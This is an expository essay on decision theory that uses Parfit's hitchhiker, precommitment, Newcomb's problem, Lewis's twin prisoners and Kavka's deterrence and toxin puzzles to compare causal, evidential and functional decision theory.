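# Is it rational to keep a commitment that costs you? The dispute between causal, evidential and functional decision theory

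## Binding oneself in advance, and two ways to judge a choice

Decision theory is the study of how an agent with given beliefs and aims should choose among her options. Since 1969, decision theorists have argued about cases in which a person benefits from being someone who will later do something to her own disadvantage. The main theories in the dispute are causal decision theory (CDT), evidential decision theory (EDT) and the much newer functional decision theory (FDT). A good case to begin with is Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit.

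*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives a version of the case with figures. An agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers her a ride into the city on condition that she visits a cash machine on arrival and hands over $1,000. The driver cannot enforce this once they arrive, but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Dying in the desert would be as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000. The dollar sums stand for utility, that is, how much the agent cares about each outcome, so they already include any guilt she would feel at cheating the driver.

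Parfit (1984) told the original story in *Reasons and Persons*, in the first person and without figures or deaths. His car breaks down in the desert at midnight, and he promises the only other driver there a great reward when they reach his home. He cannot lie convincingly, because a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away. He is also "never self-denying", meaning that he never does what he believes will be worse for himself. He knows that he would not pay, and the driver can see it, so he spends the night in the desert.

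These figures let us work out what each kind of traveller should expect before the driver decides. Suppose that she mistakes one honest promise in a hundred for a lie, and one lie in a hundred for an honest promise.

Being a payer: 0.99 × (−$1,000) + 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,990

Being a non-payer: 0.99 × (−$1,000,000) + 0.01 × $0 = −$990,000

The difference is $979,010 in favour of being a payer. Being a payer still comes out ahead if the driver is right only slightly more than half the time (50.03% is enough). Arbital's *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, an entry on an explanatory website, also notes, without the calculation, that a driver who is fairly good at reading faces is enough.

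Once the agent is in town, in front of the cash machine, the ride is over and the driver cannot take it back. She ends at −$1,000 if she pays and at $0 if she walks away. The commitment costs her utility in the sense that keeping it now leaves her worse off than another act still open to her, even though being the sort of person who keeps it was worth a great deal an hour earlier. If the driver could sue her or lived next door, keeping it would no longer leave her worse off, and there would be no puzzle.

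### Three questions about one promise

Suppose the agent in the desert can buy a binding device, such as an order to her bank, signed in front of the driver, that releases $1,000 on her arrival and that she cannot cancel. If she would otherwise refuse to pay, the order raises her expected outcome from −$990,000 to −$10,990, so she should buy it at any price below the difference. Followers of CDT and EDT agree that she should. Yudkowsky and Soares, who reject both theories, grant that agents who follow them would do better if they could bind themselves.

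Once she is bound, the bank order leaves her nothing to decide. A $5,000 penalty for not paying still leaves her a choice at the cash machine, but an easy one. Paying costs her $1,000 and refusing costs her $5,000, so every theory in the field recommends paying.

The only dispute is whether she should pay when there is no order and no forfeit, on the ground that she would have bound herself if she could. Paying for that reason is acting as if precommitted. The case for buying the device does not alone show that she should pay, because a device works by changing either what the driver sees in the desert or what the agent stands to lose in town, and paying at the cash machine without a device changes neither. Getting from "she should have bound herself" to "she should pay" requires the principle that whatever it is rational to precommit to, it is also rational to do without the precommitment.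 Yudkowsky and Soares hold a version of that principle, and their opponents deny it.

### Precommitment

Precommitment is a step taken now that fixes a later choice, by removing options or attaching penalties to them. Two economists brought the idea into their subject at almost the same time, for different purposes. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, examined its effect on other people. In his example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows it. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, or else forfeit $5,000. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in all, so the seller must accept $16,000 or lose the sale. The buyer gains by having fewer good options, provided that the seller can see the bet and cannot talk the third party out of it. Schelling applied the same idea to promises. Textbooks list the "right"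 to be sued among the legal privileges of corporations, because nobody would lend to a firm that no one could sue. Sometimes no way to commit is available. A kidnapper may want to release his prisoner in return for an oath of silence, but the prisoner, like the hitchhiker, may have no way to make his promise binding.

Strotz (1955) opened *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* with a line about Odysseus and his bonds. He imagined someone who plans his consumption over time and weights each future date by how far off it is. Unless this person discounts the future at a constant rate, the plan that is best today will no longer be best tomorrow, even if nothing unexpected happens. Strotz saw two sensible responses. The person can precommit, either irrevocably or "by contriving a penalty" for his future self. Or he can use what Strotz called consistent planning, which means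 rejecting every plan he will not in fact follow and choosing the best of those that remain. Strotz himself precommitted in a small way by taking his annual salary in twelve monthly instalments instead of nine, although he could have used the interest.

Strotz's planner binds himself against a later self with different preferences. On his account, the man of today is "a different person with a new discount function". The hitchhiker's preferences, by contrast, do not change. Both in the desert and in town, she most prefers a free ride, then a ride she pays for, then no ride. She has no weakness of will to guard against. Her information changes between the two places, and so does what her acts can still affect. Telling her to respect her earlier preferences is therefore no help, because she still has them. Strotz also saw no authority in an old plan as such, and thought it irrational to keep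 following one merely because it was optimal when it was made. A consistent planner in the desert, with no means of binding herself, would reject the plan "accept the ride, then pay" because she would not carry it out. She would then have to hope that the driver misjudged her.

### Expected utility, evidential and causal

CDT, EDT and FDT are all theories of expected utility. An option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. Parfit gives a simple example, using the term "expected benefit". If an act has a nine in ten chance of bringing a benefit B and a one in ten chance of losing twice as much, its expected benefit is 0.9B − 0.2B, or 0.7B. The three theories differ on which probabilities to use.

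In EDT, the value of an act A is

V(A) = Σ P(S|A)·u(A,S)

where the sum runs over the possible states of the world S, u(A,S) is the utility of doing A in state S, and P(S|A) is the probability of S on the supposition that the agent does A. Roughly, an act is good to the extent that it would be good news to learn that one had done it. The states have to be described in enough detail for the sum to come out right. As *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* explains, the philosopher David Lewis called a set of states "rich" when, given an act and a state, no further information about what depends on the act would alter the value.

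In CDT, the value of an act is

U(A) = Σ P(K)·u(A,K)

where each K is a hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what she does. Lewis's name for these was dependency hypotheses. She has no influence over which K is true, and so each K enters with its plain probability, P(K), and never with its probability given the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* draws the line in the same place: an outcome's probability depends on the option, and CDT takes that dependence to be causal rather than merely evidential. There are other ways to write the theory down. The philosopher Armendt counts four, due to Gibbard and Harper, Skyrms, Lewis and Sobel, and judges them very much alike in spirit, though with philosophically significant differences.

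An example from Yudkowsky and Soares shows how the two formulas can give different answers. An agent may take a $1 bill or a $100 bill, but not both. People who pass over $100 for $1 usually have a reason, perhaps that a strange man nearby is buying $1 bills for $1,000. Using made-up figures, let the chance of such a buyer be one in five given that she takes the $1, and one in a thousand overall. Then V(take $1) = 0.2 × 1,000 + 0.8 × 1 = $200.80, which is more than $100. But U(take $1) = 0.001 × 1,000 + 0.999 × 1, or about $2, because taking the $1 is evidence of a buyer but doesn't cause one to be there. Defenders of EDT would say, with some justification, that an agent who knows her own reasons will not treat her act as this kind of evidence, so the example is more useful for illustrating the difference between the formulas than as an objection to EDT.

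At the cash machine, the formulas agree. The agent knows that she is in town, so the probability that she is there is 1 whether she pays or not:

V(pay) = 1 × (−$1,000) = −$1,000

V(refuse) = 1 × $0 = $0

The causal calculation gives the same result. Under every dependency hypothesis she takes seriously, she is alive and in the city, and paying leaves her $1,000 worse off. The driver's 99% accuracy no longer affects the calculation, because it mattered only to whether she would get a ride, and she has already had it.

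For EDT, everything hangs on that certainty. Suppose that the agent faints after making her promise, and must settle whether to pay before she learns whether she is in the car or still on the sand. Her choice is now evidence about how the driver read her. If it matches the driver's reading 99% of the time, V(pay) = −$10,990 and V(refuse) = −$990,000, and a follower of EDT pays. A follower of CDT still refuses. Let p be her probability that she is in the car. Then

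U(pay) = p × (−$1,000) + (1 − p) × (−$1,000,000)

U(refuse) = p × $0 + (1 − p) × (−$1,000,000)

and refusing is better by $1,000 × p, whatever p may be. So the EDT agent would pay in ignorance, and it is only on looking out of the window that she changes her mind.

Both agents can foresee all this from the desert, so neither can honestly say that she will pay. The driver detects the lie and leaves her to die. Parfit rejected the reply that the agent should just decide to pay because that decision would save her life. He argued that she knows paying will be worse for her after the ride, and knows that she never does what will be worse for her. She therefore knows that she will not pay, and nobody can decide to do what they know they will not do. If she does manage to decide it, she was wrong to think herself never self-denying. Agents who follow FDT do pay, because they treat the driver's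 reading of them as depending on the output of their decision procedure.

### What agents of a kind obtain, and what is best in the situation

Someone who calls the payer rational might be praising an act, a disposition or a policy. The act is handing over the money. The disposition is a standing tendency to act in a certain way, which the driver detects in the agent's face. A policy is a rule that assigns an act to each situation the agent might be in, such as "promise in the desert, and pay in town". Paying is the worse of the two acts at the cash machine, but it belongs to the better disposition and the better policy. These judgments are consistent. Parfit said of his own case that the bad effects come from his disposition and not from anything he does, and he accepted that a person can have good reason to make himself irrational.

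One way to judge a decision theory is by what its followers obtain. Yudkowsky and Soares call this measure "utility achieved", the utility one would expect an agent to attain on average if she faced the problem repeatedly. By this standard, the figures that matter are −$10,990 and −$990,000. On this view, a theory of choice is meant to help people get what they want, so a theory whose followers die in the desert has failed.

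The rival standard compares the agent's options at the moment she chooses, holding fixed whatever her act can no longer affect. At the cash machine, paying yields −$1,000 and refusing yields $0, so refusing is better. Someone who holds this view can accept every number in the other calculation. She will say that it shows which disposition to want, and perhaps to pay for, but not what to do at the cash machine. She will add that the comparison between payers and non-payers is lopsided, since the driver gave rides to nearly all the payers and almost none of the non-payers. To compare choices, one should compare people with the same options, and of two travellers who have both reached the city, the one who refuses to pay goes home $1,000 richer. Her opponent will reply that few non-payers are ever in that position, since the driver brings only one in a hundred of them to town.

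## 1969 to 1981: Newcomb's problem and why two-boxers are not rich

Parfit's hitchhiker knows that she has had her ride when she decides whether to pay, but in Newcomb's problem, which started the dispute, the agent has to choose without knowing whether she has had her reward. William Newcomb, a physicist at the Livermore laboratory in California, devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969 in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. Nozick had first heard it in 1963 and admitted that he was not satisfied with his attempts to work through it. *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (Schmidtz and Wright, 2008) records that he came back to it in 1974 and again in 1993.

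A being who is very good at predicting people's choices sets two boxes before the agent. The first holds $1,000. The second holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take both boxes (two-boxing) or only the second (one-boxing). If the being predicted that she would take only the second box, it put the million there. If it predicted that she would take both, or that she would choose at random, such as by tossing a coin, it put nothing there. The being has already made its prediction, so her choice cannot change what the boxes hold, and she knows all of this. Nozick gave no figure for the being's accuracy but asked the reader to imagine having "enormous confidence" in it. Later writers usually supply a number, and Yudkowsky and Soares use 99%.

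| | The being predicted one box | The being predicted both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

### Dominance against expected utility

Nozick's title refers to two principles that most people accept until they see this table. One is dominance, the principle that you should choose an act if it has a better outcome than its rival whatever the state of the world. Taking both boxes is $1,000 better in each column, so dominance favours two-boxing.

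The other principle is to maximise expected utility. According to the *Preface to this edition* (2016) in the reissue of a book by the philosopher Ellery Eells, most philosophers in 1969 knew this principle in Richard Jeffrey's version, which is EDT's formula for V. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time about both kinds of chooser, it gives

V(one box) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

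V(both boxes) = 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

These are also the average winnings we should expect in a large group of one-boxers and a large group of two-boxers.

The conflict does not depend on such an impressive predictor. If the being is right with probability p, then

V(one box) − V(both boxes) = 2,000,000p − 1,001,000

which is positive as soon as p exceeds 50.05%. Gallow, in *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, a review of a collection of essays on the subject, tells the story with an evil genius who is right only 60% of the time. She has given you a sealed envelope. It contains a cheque for £1,000,000 if she predicted that you would now hand her £1,000, and a cheque for £1,000 if she predicted that you would keep your money. By the evidential formula, paying her is worth £599,400 and keeping your money £400,600, even though the cheque is already yours.

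Dominance needs some restriction, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows. A student reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass his exam or fail it, so he should not study. He ignores the fact that studying makes him more likely to pass. Dominance is therefore unsafe when the act influences which state obtains. In Newcomb's problem, the act has no influence on the prediction, but it is very good evidence of what was predicted. CDT and EDT disagree about whether influence or evidence determines if dominance applies.

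Relabelling the table's columns "the being was right" and "the being was wrong" can make one-boxing come out ahead, but the agent can influence which of these is true. One-boxing now yields $1,000,000 or $0 and two-boxing yields $1,000 or $1,001,000, so neither act dominates. If the agent also gives "right" a probability of 99% whatever she does, one-boxing has the higher expected payoff. With the prediction fixed, however, switching from one box to both turns a correct prediction into a mistaken one, or the reverse. The new columns therefore have the same defect as the student's "pass" and "fail".

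CDT restores the agreement between the two principles by changing the probabilities. Let q be the agent's probability that the million is in the box. Since her act cannot affect this, q is the same for both acts:

U(one box) = q × $1,000,000

U(both boxes) = q × $1,001,000 + (1 − q) × $1,000 = q × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing is better by $1,000 for every value of q. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robert Stalnaker proposed a solution of this kind in a letter to David Lewis in 1972, and Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed it in print in 1978. In their version, the agent considers the probability that the being would have predicted one-boxing if she were to take one box. That probability is q, because taking one box would not affect the prediction.

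Some people who accept all this for a fallible predictor reject it for a perfect one. Nozick defended one-boxing when the predictor is perfect and two-boxing otherwise. If the predictor cannot err, two cells of the table never occur, and the choice seems to be between $1,000,000 and $1,000. Howard Sobel, a defender of CDT, argued that certainty changes nothing, because an agent who takes one box is sure of her million but would still have had $1,000 more if she had taken both. This is consistent, but it means basing the choice on what would have happened in a case that we know never happens.

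### The argument from riches

One-boxers ask why two-boxers aren't rich if they're so smart. This "why ain'cha rich?" argument runs as follows.

1. People who take one box end up with $990,000 on average.
2. People who take both boxes end up with $11,000 on average.
3. So one-boxers end up far richer, on average, than two-boxers.
4. The agent knows this before she chooses.
5. So it is irrational for her to take both boxes.

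Premises 1 and 2 are arithmetic, 3 follows from them, and 4 is part of the story. The dispute is over the step to 5, from "foreseeably richer" to "more rational". That step needs a further premise, roughly that it is irrational to choose an option when those who choose another foreseeably do better.

A medical case challenges that premise. In the smoking lesion problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares credit to Brian Skyrms, an arterial lesion causes both a love of smoking and, in 99% of those who have it, a fatal cancer. Smoking itself does not cause cancer, and people without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time. The agent cannot tell whether she has the lesion. She values smoking at $1,000 and escaping the cancer at $1,000,000.

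To work out the evidential values, we also need to know how common the lesion is among smokers and abstainers. Using made-up figures, let 80% of smokers have it and 20% of abstainers. The chance of cancer is then 79.4% given that she smokes and 20.6% given that she does not, so

V(smoke) = $1,000 + 0.206 × $1,000,000 = $207,000

V(abstain) = 0.794 × $1,000,000 = $794,000

EDT seems to imply that she should abstain, and so give up a free benefit, since abstaining does not remove a lesion. CDT implies that she should smoke, because smoking adds $1,000 whether or not she has one. Yet she knows that abstainers foreseeably do much better than smokers. If the step from 4 to 5 were good in general, it would show that she ought to give up smoking to avoid a cancer that smoking does not cause.

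Defenders of EDT reply that the lesion must cause smoking through a desire to smoke, a "tickle" that the agent can feel. Once she has noticed it, they argue, her choice gives her no further evidence about the lesion, so EDT permits her to smoke. Eells, who developed this "tickle" defence, used the same reasoning to argue that EDT recommends two-boxing in Newcomb's problem, which makes the defence of little use to a one-boxer.

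Gibbard and Harper had argued that no rational agent could consistently both take one box and smoke. Someone who wants to do both needs a relevant difference between the predictor and the lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares reply by imagining that a follower of CDT is offered two contracts, one that binds her to take one box, before the predictor makes its prediction, and one that binds her not to smoke, before the cancer spreads. She would gladly sign the first and refuse the second, because only the first causes her prospects to improve. So even by the standards of CDT, the two problems differ in a way that matters to choice.

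A causal decision theorist can grant this and attribute the difference to timing. The first contract comes early enough to influence the prediction, but a decision made in front of the boxes comes too late. The contrast is still a good answer to anyone who dismisses one-boxing as another case of refusing to smoke. It leaves open whether an agent who has signed nothing should take one box, just as a reason to sign the bank order in the desert leaves open whether to pay without it.

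### The two-boxers' reply

Gibbard and Harper (1978) accepted that two-boxers end up poor but denied that this makes them irrational. They argued that if a good predictor of behaviour richly rewards people he predicts to be irrational, then irrational people will be rich. On this view, one-boxers' winnings result from the predictor's policy and are not evidence of good judgement.

In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), Lewis took the same side and argued that two-boxers "never were given any choice about whether to have a million". A two-boxer who finds the second box empty could have had $1,000 or nothing, and she took the $1,000. A one-boxer who finds it full could have had $1,001,000 and settled for $1,000,000. The being misjudged a few people in each group, but most of the difference in wealth was in place before anyone chose. Lewis preferred to say that the being "pre-rewards" irrationality,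 so that nobody would think the irrational choice causes the reward. James Joyce later built a fuller defence of CDT on this reply, and recent writers have asked whether a fair comparison of riches must be between people who had equal opportunities.

The reply depends on the premise that one-boxing is irrational, which is the point in dispute. Lewis saw this difficulty and asked whether the moral was only more two-boxer doctrine, which one-boxers could consistently deny, or common ground. Perhaps everyone should admit that, whatever rationality turns out to be, a good enough predictor could arrange for irrational people to be rich. If so, one-boxers would have to agree that someone can be foreseeably richer and still irrational, and their argument from riches would fail.

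### Lewis's proof

To test whether one-boxers must accept the moral, Lewis imagined that the predictor changes his rule. Until now he has left a million for people he expected to make the choice that is irrational according to CDT. He announces that from now on he will leave a million if and only if he predicts the choice that is irrational according to EDT, whichever that is. If neither choice is, he will never leave a million. He predicts as well as before, and the agent is convinced, or nearly so, that he has predicted her choice correctly.

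Let a be the agent's probability that the million is there given that she takes one box, and b her probability that it is there given that she takes both. If utility goes by money,

V(one box) = 1,000,000a

V(both boxes) = 1,000,000b + 1,000

Under EDT, one-boxing is worse than two-boxing exactly when a is less than b + 0.001, where 0.001 is the sure thousand as a fraction of the million.

- **a < b + 0.001.** One-boxing is irrational by EDT, so the predictor rewards it. The agent expects him to have foreseen her choice, so a is close to 1 and b is close to 0. But then a is greater than b + 0.001, which contradicts the assumption.
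- **a = b + 0.001.** The choices tie and neither is irrational, so the predictor leaves nothing in either case. Then a and b are both 0, and the gap of 0.001 between them has vanished.
- **a > b + 0.001.** Two-boxing is irrational by EDT, so the predictor rewards it. Then a is close to 0 and b is close to 1, and a is less than b + 0.001 after all.

Every case contradicts itself, so the new problem is impossible. EDT ranks acts by what the agent can expect given that she does them, and a convincing announcement that one act will bring a million raises the expectation for that act. A predictor who promises to reward the act EDT calls irrational therefore makes it rational by EDT's standard. He can still reward the act CDT calls irrational, because announcing a reward for predicted one-boxing leaves two-boxing $1,000 better by the causal formula, whatever value the announcement gives to q.

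Lewis closes with an objection that had come up in discussion, that the new problem may be possible after all. On this view, a follower of EDT who faces it takes both boxes and finds no million. She reasons that she will do whatever is rational by EDT, that the predictor will have foreseen this, and that there is almost certainly no million for her, so it is rational to take both boxes and have her thousand. Because she is certain that she will not take only one box, the probability of a million given that she takes only one is undefined, as calculating it would mean dividing by zero. The contradiction in the first case therefore never arises.

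He answers that nobody can be in this position while still deliberating. If the agent is already certain what she will do, she has no decision left to make, and the distinction between acts that are rational and irrational by EDT no longer applies to her. If she is not certain, she must be unsure of her beliefs, her desires, or the standard of rationality she will follow. Lewis thought the last was the most plausible here. But then she cannot start out certain that she will do what EDT recommends, contrary to the objection's premise.

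This answer assumes that a person who is still deliberating gives some probability to each of her options. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Isaac Levi rejected this assumption because he held that someone who is deciding what to do has no degrees of belief about what she will do. If he was right, the conditional probabilities in the proof have no basis, but neither do those in the evidential formula, so his objection does not help defend EDT.

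### Why it is a standoff

Lewis, a two-boxer, reported the result with regret. He had hoped to show that both sides could accept the two-boxers' moral, but found that one-boxers can consistently reject it. By their standard, an agent cannot be sure, when she chooses, that she will be rich if she chooses irrationally and not if she chooses rationally. A predictor could still reward irrationality without anybody expecting it. But two-boxers cannot appeal to that exception, because they knew they would probably find the second box empty.

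The proof does not show that one-boxers are right either, because it derives what follows from their standard of rationality without giving anyone a reason to adopt it. A two-boxer who judges acts by the causal formula can consistently believe that the being rewards irrationality and that her own poverty does not show she chose irrationally. The inference from "foreseeably richer" to "more rational" is sound for anyone who already accepts EDT, but a follower of CDT has no reason to make it. So neither the argument from riches nor the reply to it gives opponents a reason to change their minds.

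EDT protects its followers from the taunt that followers of CDT face, but only when the taunt concerns what they expect at the moment of choice. In Parfit's hitchhiker, the driver gives rides to people she expects to pay, but EDT tells the hitchhiker not to pay once she is in town. The proof does not cover this case because it requires the agent to believe, whichever act she considers, that the predictor foresaw it. A hitchhiker who considers refusing in town must conclude that the driver misjudged her. A predictor can therefore knowingly reward what EDT will later count as irrational, provided that the agent sees the reward before she chooses. So a hitchhiker who pays could ask followers of EDT why they are not rich.

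### Two prisoners who think alike

Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that Newcomb's problem does not need an uncanny being with a million dollars to give away. This matters because readers may doubt that a theory of choice should be judged by so strange a case. In the prisoner's dilemma, a standard case in game theory, two people each do better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. In Lewis's version, two prisoners sit in separate rooms, each with a transparent box containing $1,000. Either may take the thousand. If one declines it, the other receives a million.

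| | The other declines | The other takes the $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| I decline | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| I take the $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The figures are those of Newcomb's problem, and Lewis argued that the remaining differences are inessential. The prediction need not come before the choice, as long as the choice has no causal effect on it. Nobody even has to make a prediction, as long as the million depends on some process from which one could have predicted the choice. The best such process would be to put a replica of the agent in a replica of her situation and see what the replica does. The easiest replica to find is another person in the same position, such as a fellow prisoner.

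The replica need not be very accurate. The agent has some estimate of how reliably the other person's choice matches her own, averaged over her two options. Lewis showed that CDT and EDT disagree whenever this estimate is greater than (1 + r)/2, where r is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. Here r is 0.001, so the threshold is 50.05%, as in Newcomb's problem. It is this low largely because the stakes are so unequal. If the selfish act gained half as much as the other person's cooperation was worth, r would be 0.5 and the threshold would be 75%. Lewis granted that both theories recommend the selfish act when the estimate falls below the threshold.

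At the other extreme are perfect psychological twins, each of whom knows that the other reasons exactly as she does. Nozick discussed this case in 1969, and Yudkowsky and Soares use it to introduce their theory. Twins who follow EDT decline the thousand, because declining is excellent evidence that the other twin declines too, and each gets $1,000,000. Twins who follow CDT take it, because neither twin's choice affects the other's, and each gets $1,000. Lewis, who considered this the same question as Newcomb's problem and was a two-boxer, held that taking the thousand is rational however alike the prisoners are and however certain they are that they will decide alike.

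The two-boxers' reply is harder to make in the case of the twins. Nobody in this story sets out to reward irrationality, and whether the millions are paid depends only on what the prisoners do. A follower of CDT can still say that she could not choose whether to get her million, because that depended on her twin. But her twin can say the same of her, and both stay poor because they both follow CDT.

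Lewis thought that prisoner's dilemmas were "deplorably common in real life", and used this point against people who refuse to trust their judgement about strange cases. Gallow mentions other everyday candidates. A voter's ballot almost never decides an election, but her voting is evidence that people like her are voting too. A Calvinist who resists temptation gains evidence that God has already chosen him for heaven. José Luis Bermúdez, in the volume that Gallow reviews, denies that realistic choices of this sort are Newcomb problems. He argues that a person can usually gather all the readily available evidence before deciding, so her act tells her nothing new, and EDT and CDT agree. This objection is reasonable for voters, who can consult polls. It is weaker for the twins, because each knows that they reason alike but cannot learn what the other will do before deciding herself.

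Twins who follow CDT would sign an enforceable agreement that bound them both to decline the thousand, because each twin's signature would cause the other to decline, which would get the signer a million. Without an agreement, each takes the thousand, although she can foresee that the other will do the same.

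## 1978 to 1984: deterrent threats, the toxin puzzle and rational irrationality

A signed agreement would help Lewis's twins because it would bind them. Between 1978 and 1984, Gregory Kavka, David Lewis and Derek Parfit examined cases in which an agent could gain as much just by really intending to do something costly, because people who could detect the intention would treat her better. It is unclear whether a rational person can form such an intention, and whether she should act on it if she does.

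### Intending to retaliate

Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, imagined a nuclear power, N, whose rival would probably attack unless N intended to strike back. A bluff would probably fail because leaks or spies would expose it. But if the attack came, striking back would kill many millions of innocent people and might add enough fallout to destroy the human race. N would then have conclusive moral reasons not to strike back.

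Kavka concluded that it can be right to form an intention that would be wrong to carry out. We usually judge an intention by the intended act, because an intention seldom has important effects apart from that act. A deterrent intention also has what Kavka called "autonomous effects", since it changes what the other side does. If deterrence works, nobody performs the intended act.

Lewis (1984), in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*, distinguished this paradox about morality from a paradox about rationality, in which forming an intention serves the agent's ends but carrying it out would not. Kavka had also briefly discussed the paradox about rationality, using the example of a small country that deters a larger one because it is disposed to resist any invasion, even when resistance would be suicidal.

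Suppose peace is worth 0 to the small country, submitting to an invasion −100, and resisting one −150. Suppose also that the country will resist if it intends to.

| | Chance of invasion | Utility if invaded | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intends to resist | 5% | −150 | −7.5 |
| Does not intend to resist | 60% | −100 | −60 |

The intention to resist is well worth having, and would be worth having even if it only cut the chance of invasion from 60% to just under 40%. But once the troops have crossed the border, the chance of invasion no longer matters, and resisting yields −150 while submitting yields −100.

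Parfit's hitchhiker faces a similar choice in town, but she has to pay only if her plan has worked and being a payer has saved her life. The small country has to resist only if its plan has failed, so the most it can say for its policy is that it had made peace likely.

The country would do better still, at −5, if it intended to resist but submitted when invaded. But leaders who already plan to submit do not intend to resist, and Kavka's rival would probably find this out.

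### Whether a rational agent can form the intention

Kavka then argued that a rational and morally good agent in N's position cannot form the intention to retaliate. She knows there would be conclusive moral reasons against retaliating. If she does not treat them as conclusive, she is not good, and if she does but is disposed to retaliate anyway, she is not rational. She could pledge to retaliate, but Kavka counted this only as trying to form the intention.

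His diagnosis was that an intention is part of two acts, completing the act of forming the intention and beginning the act intended. We can therefore assess an intention by what forming it achieves or by the agent's reasons for carrying it out, and in cases of deterrence the two assessments conflict.

An agent who cannot simply decide to retaliate may still be able to arrange for retaliation. Kavka noted that she could precommit by handing control to a vengeful person or to a machine. Failing that, she could try to make herself vengeful, perhaps through re-education. He compared her to a lazy student who enrols at a good college hoping to pick up his classmates' habits. Kavka thought it could be right to corrupt oneself in this way. He answered the objection that bluffing would be easier by saying that she could do both. If the disaster is bad enough, even a small chance of acquiring the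 intention makes the attempt worthwhile.

Lewis agreed with Kavka that it can be right to form an intention and wrong to fulfil it. The philosopher David Gauthier, who argued that retaliating can be rational because it was rational to form the intention, had called this position inconsistent. Lewis answered that forming an intention today and retaliating tomorrow are separate acts, and that we should judge each on its merits. He admitted the sad consequence that the right act of forming an intention may cause the wrong act of retaliating.

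In a footnote, Lewis raised a harder objection to his own view. To give yourself an intention, you have to give yourself something that will motivate you to carry it out, which seems to be a desire. Once you have that desire, carrying out the intention serves your ends, so it is rational after all. Lewis replied that this is true only in a minimal sense if the new desire clashes with all your others, because acting on it satisfies that one desire but does not serve your desires as a whole.

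MacIntosh (1991), in *Preference's Progress*, was more willing to let new preferences determine what is rational. He argued that a rational agent facing a prisoner's dilemma should revise her preferences so that she prefers to cooperate with people whose preferences are suitable. Cooperating with them then has the highest expected utility by her new preferences. If such a revision is psychologically possible, it is another way to bind oneself. A hitchhiker who came to care more about paying than about keeping $1,000 would prefer to pay once in town, so the puzzle would not arise.

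Lewis also denied that actual nuclear deterrence is paradoxical. After an attack, a commander could not know that retaliation would achieve only vengeance, since it might stop the war or destroy weapons the enemy had not yet fired. Lewis thought that the intention to retaliate only when it might do some good was frightening enough to deter anyone. That is a good reason to keep the paradox out of defence policy, but it does not answer the question about rationality, which Kavka's next example raises without involving war.

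### The toxin puzzle

Kavka (1983), in *The Toxin Puzzle*, described an offer from an eccentric billionaire. He shows you a vial of toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you $1,000,000 tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink the toxin tomorrow afternoon. A brain scanner that you have every reason to trust will detect whether you have the intention. If you do, the money will be in your account hours before it is time to drink, and you are free to change your mind and keep it.

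Suppose you would pay $10,000 to avoid the illness. If you have won, drinking leaves you with the equivalent of $990,000 and not drinking leaves you with $1,000,000. If you have lost, drinking costs you the equivalent of $10,000 and not drinking costs you nothing. Not drinking is $10,000 better in both cases, so it dominates drinking, as two-boxing dominates one-boxing in Newcomb's problem. But unlike the agent in that problem, you can check your bank balance before you decide, so EDT as well as CDT recommends not drinking.

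Kavka ruled out anything that would give you a separate reason to drink. The billionaire's terms forbid arrangements such as promising to drink to somebody who would never release you, hiring a hitman to kill you if you don't drink, or signing a contract that gives everything you own to your least favourite political party unless you drink. They also forbid paying a hypnotist to implant the intention or making yourself forget the facts. You do not take special pride in keeping promises to yourself, so making one would not help either.

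You also cannot find evidence that only people who drink get the money. Either you are the first person to receive the offer, or past winners drank less often than past losers.

You also have no moral reason to drink. The billionaire has said that you do not have to, so you would not be cheating him by refusing, whereas a hitchhiker who refuses to pay breaks her promise to someone who saved her life. The toxin puzzle is therefore a cleaner test of whether a good reason to have intended an act is also a reason to do it.

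The scanner does not have to be perfect. Wapner (2024) calculates the expected payoff with a fallible lie detector, and puts the accuracy of current methods at 70% to 80%. At 70%, someone who has the intention can expect $700,000 and someone who only claims to have it can expect $300,000. At 80%, the figures are $800,000 and $200,000. In both cases, having the intention raises the expected payoff by far more than enough to make up for a day of illness.

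If you plan to form the intention tonight and change your mind in the morning, you do not intend to drink the toxin. At most, as Kavka put it, you intend to intend to drink it.

He drew two conclusions. One was that intentions are dispositions to act, based on reasons to act. If they were inner performances or commands to oneself, you could simply produce one at midnight. But you have no reason to drink the toxin and a good reason not to, so you cannot intend to drink it. Kavka argued that our reasons for acting constrain what we can intend, just as our evidence constrains what we can believe.

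Kavka also concluded that reasons for intending to do something can differ from reasons for doing it. The million-dollar prize gives you a reason to intend to drink the toxin, but no reason to drink it. We judge an intention both by its consequences and by whether the intended act is rational, and here the two standards conflict. He thought that you must therefore fail to intend rationally, fail to act rationally, or lose some other part of your rationality, such as your correct belief that you can win without drinking.

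### Explaining the obstacle

Most philosophers agree that an ordinary person could not win the million just by deciding to drink, but disagree about why. Rudy-Hiller's *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* (2019) reviews the main explanations. On one view, we can form an intention by deliberating only if we consider reasons for the intended act, and the million is a reason only for having the intention. Rudy-Hiller thinks this is too strict, because people do form intentions for the sake of having them. Someone may settle tonight what she will do tomorrow so that she can stop thinking about it.

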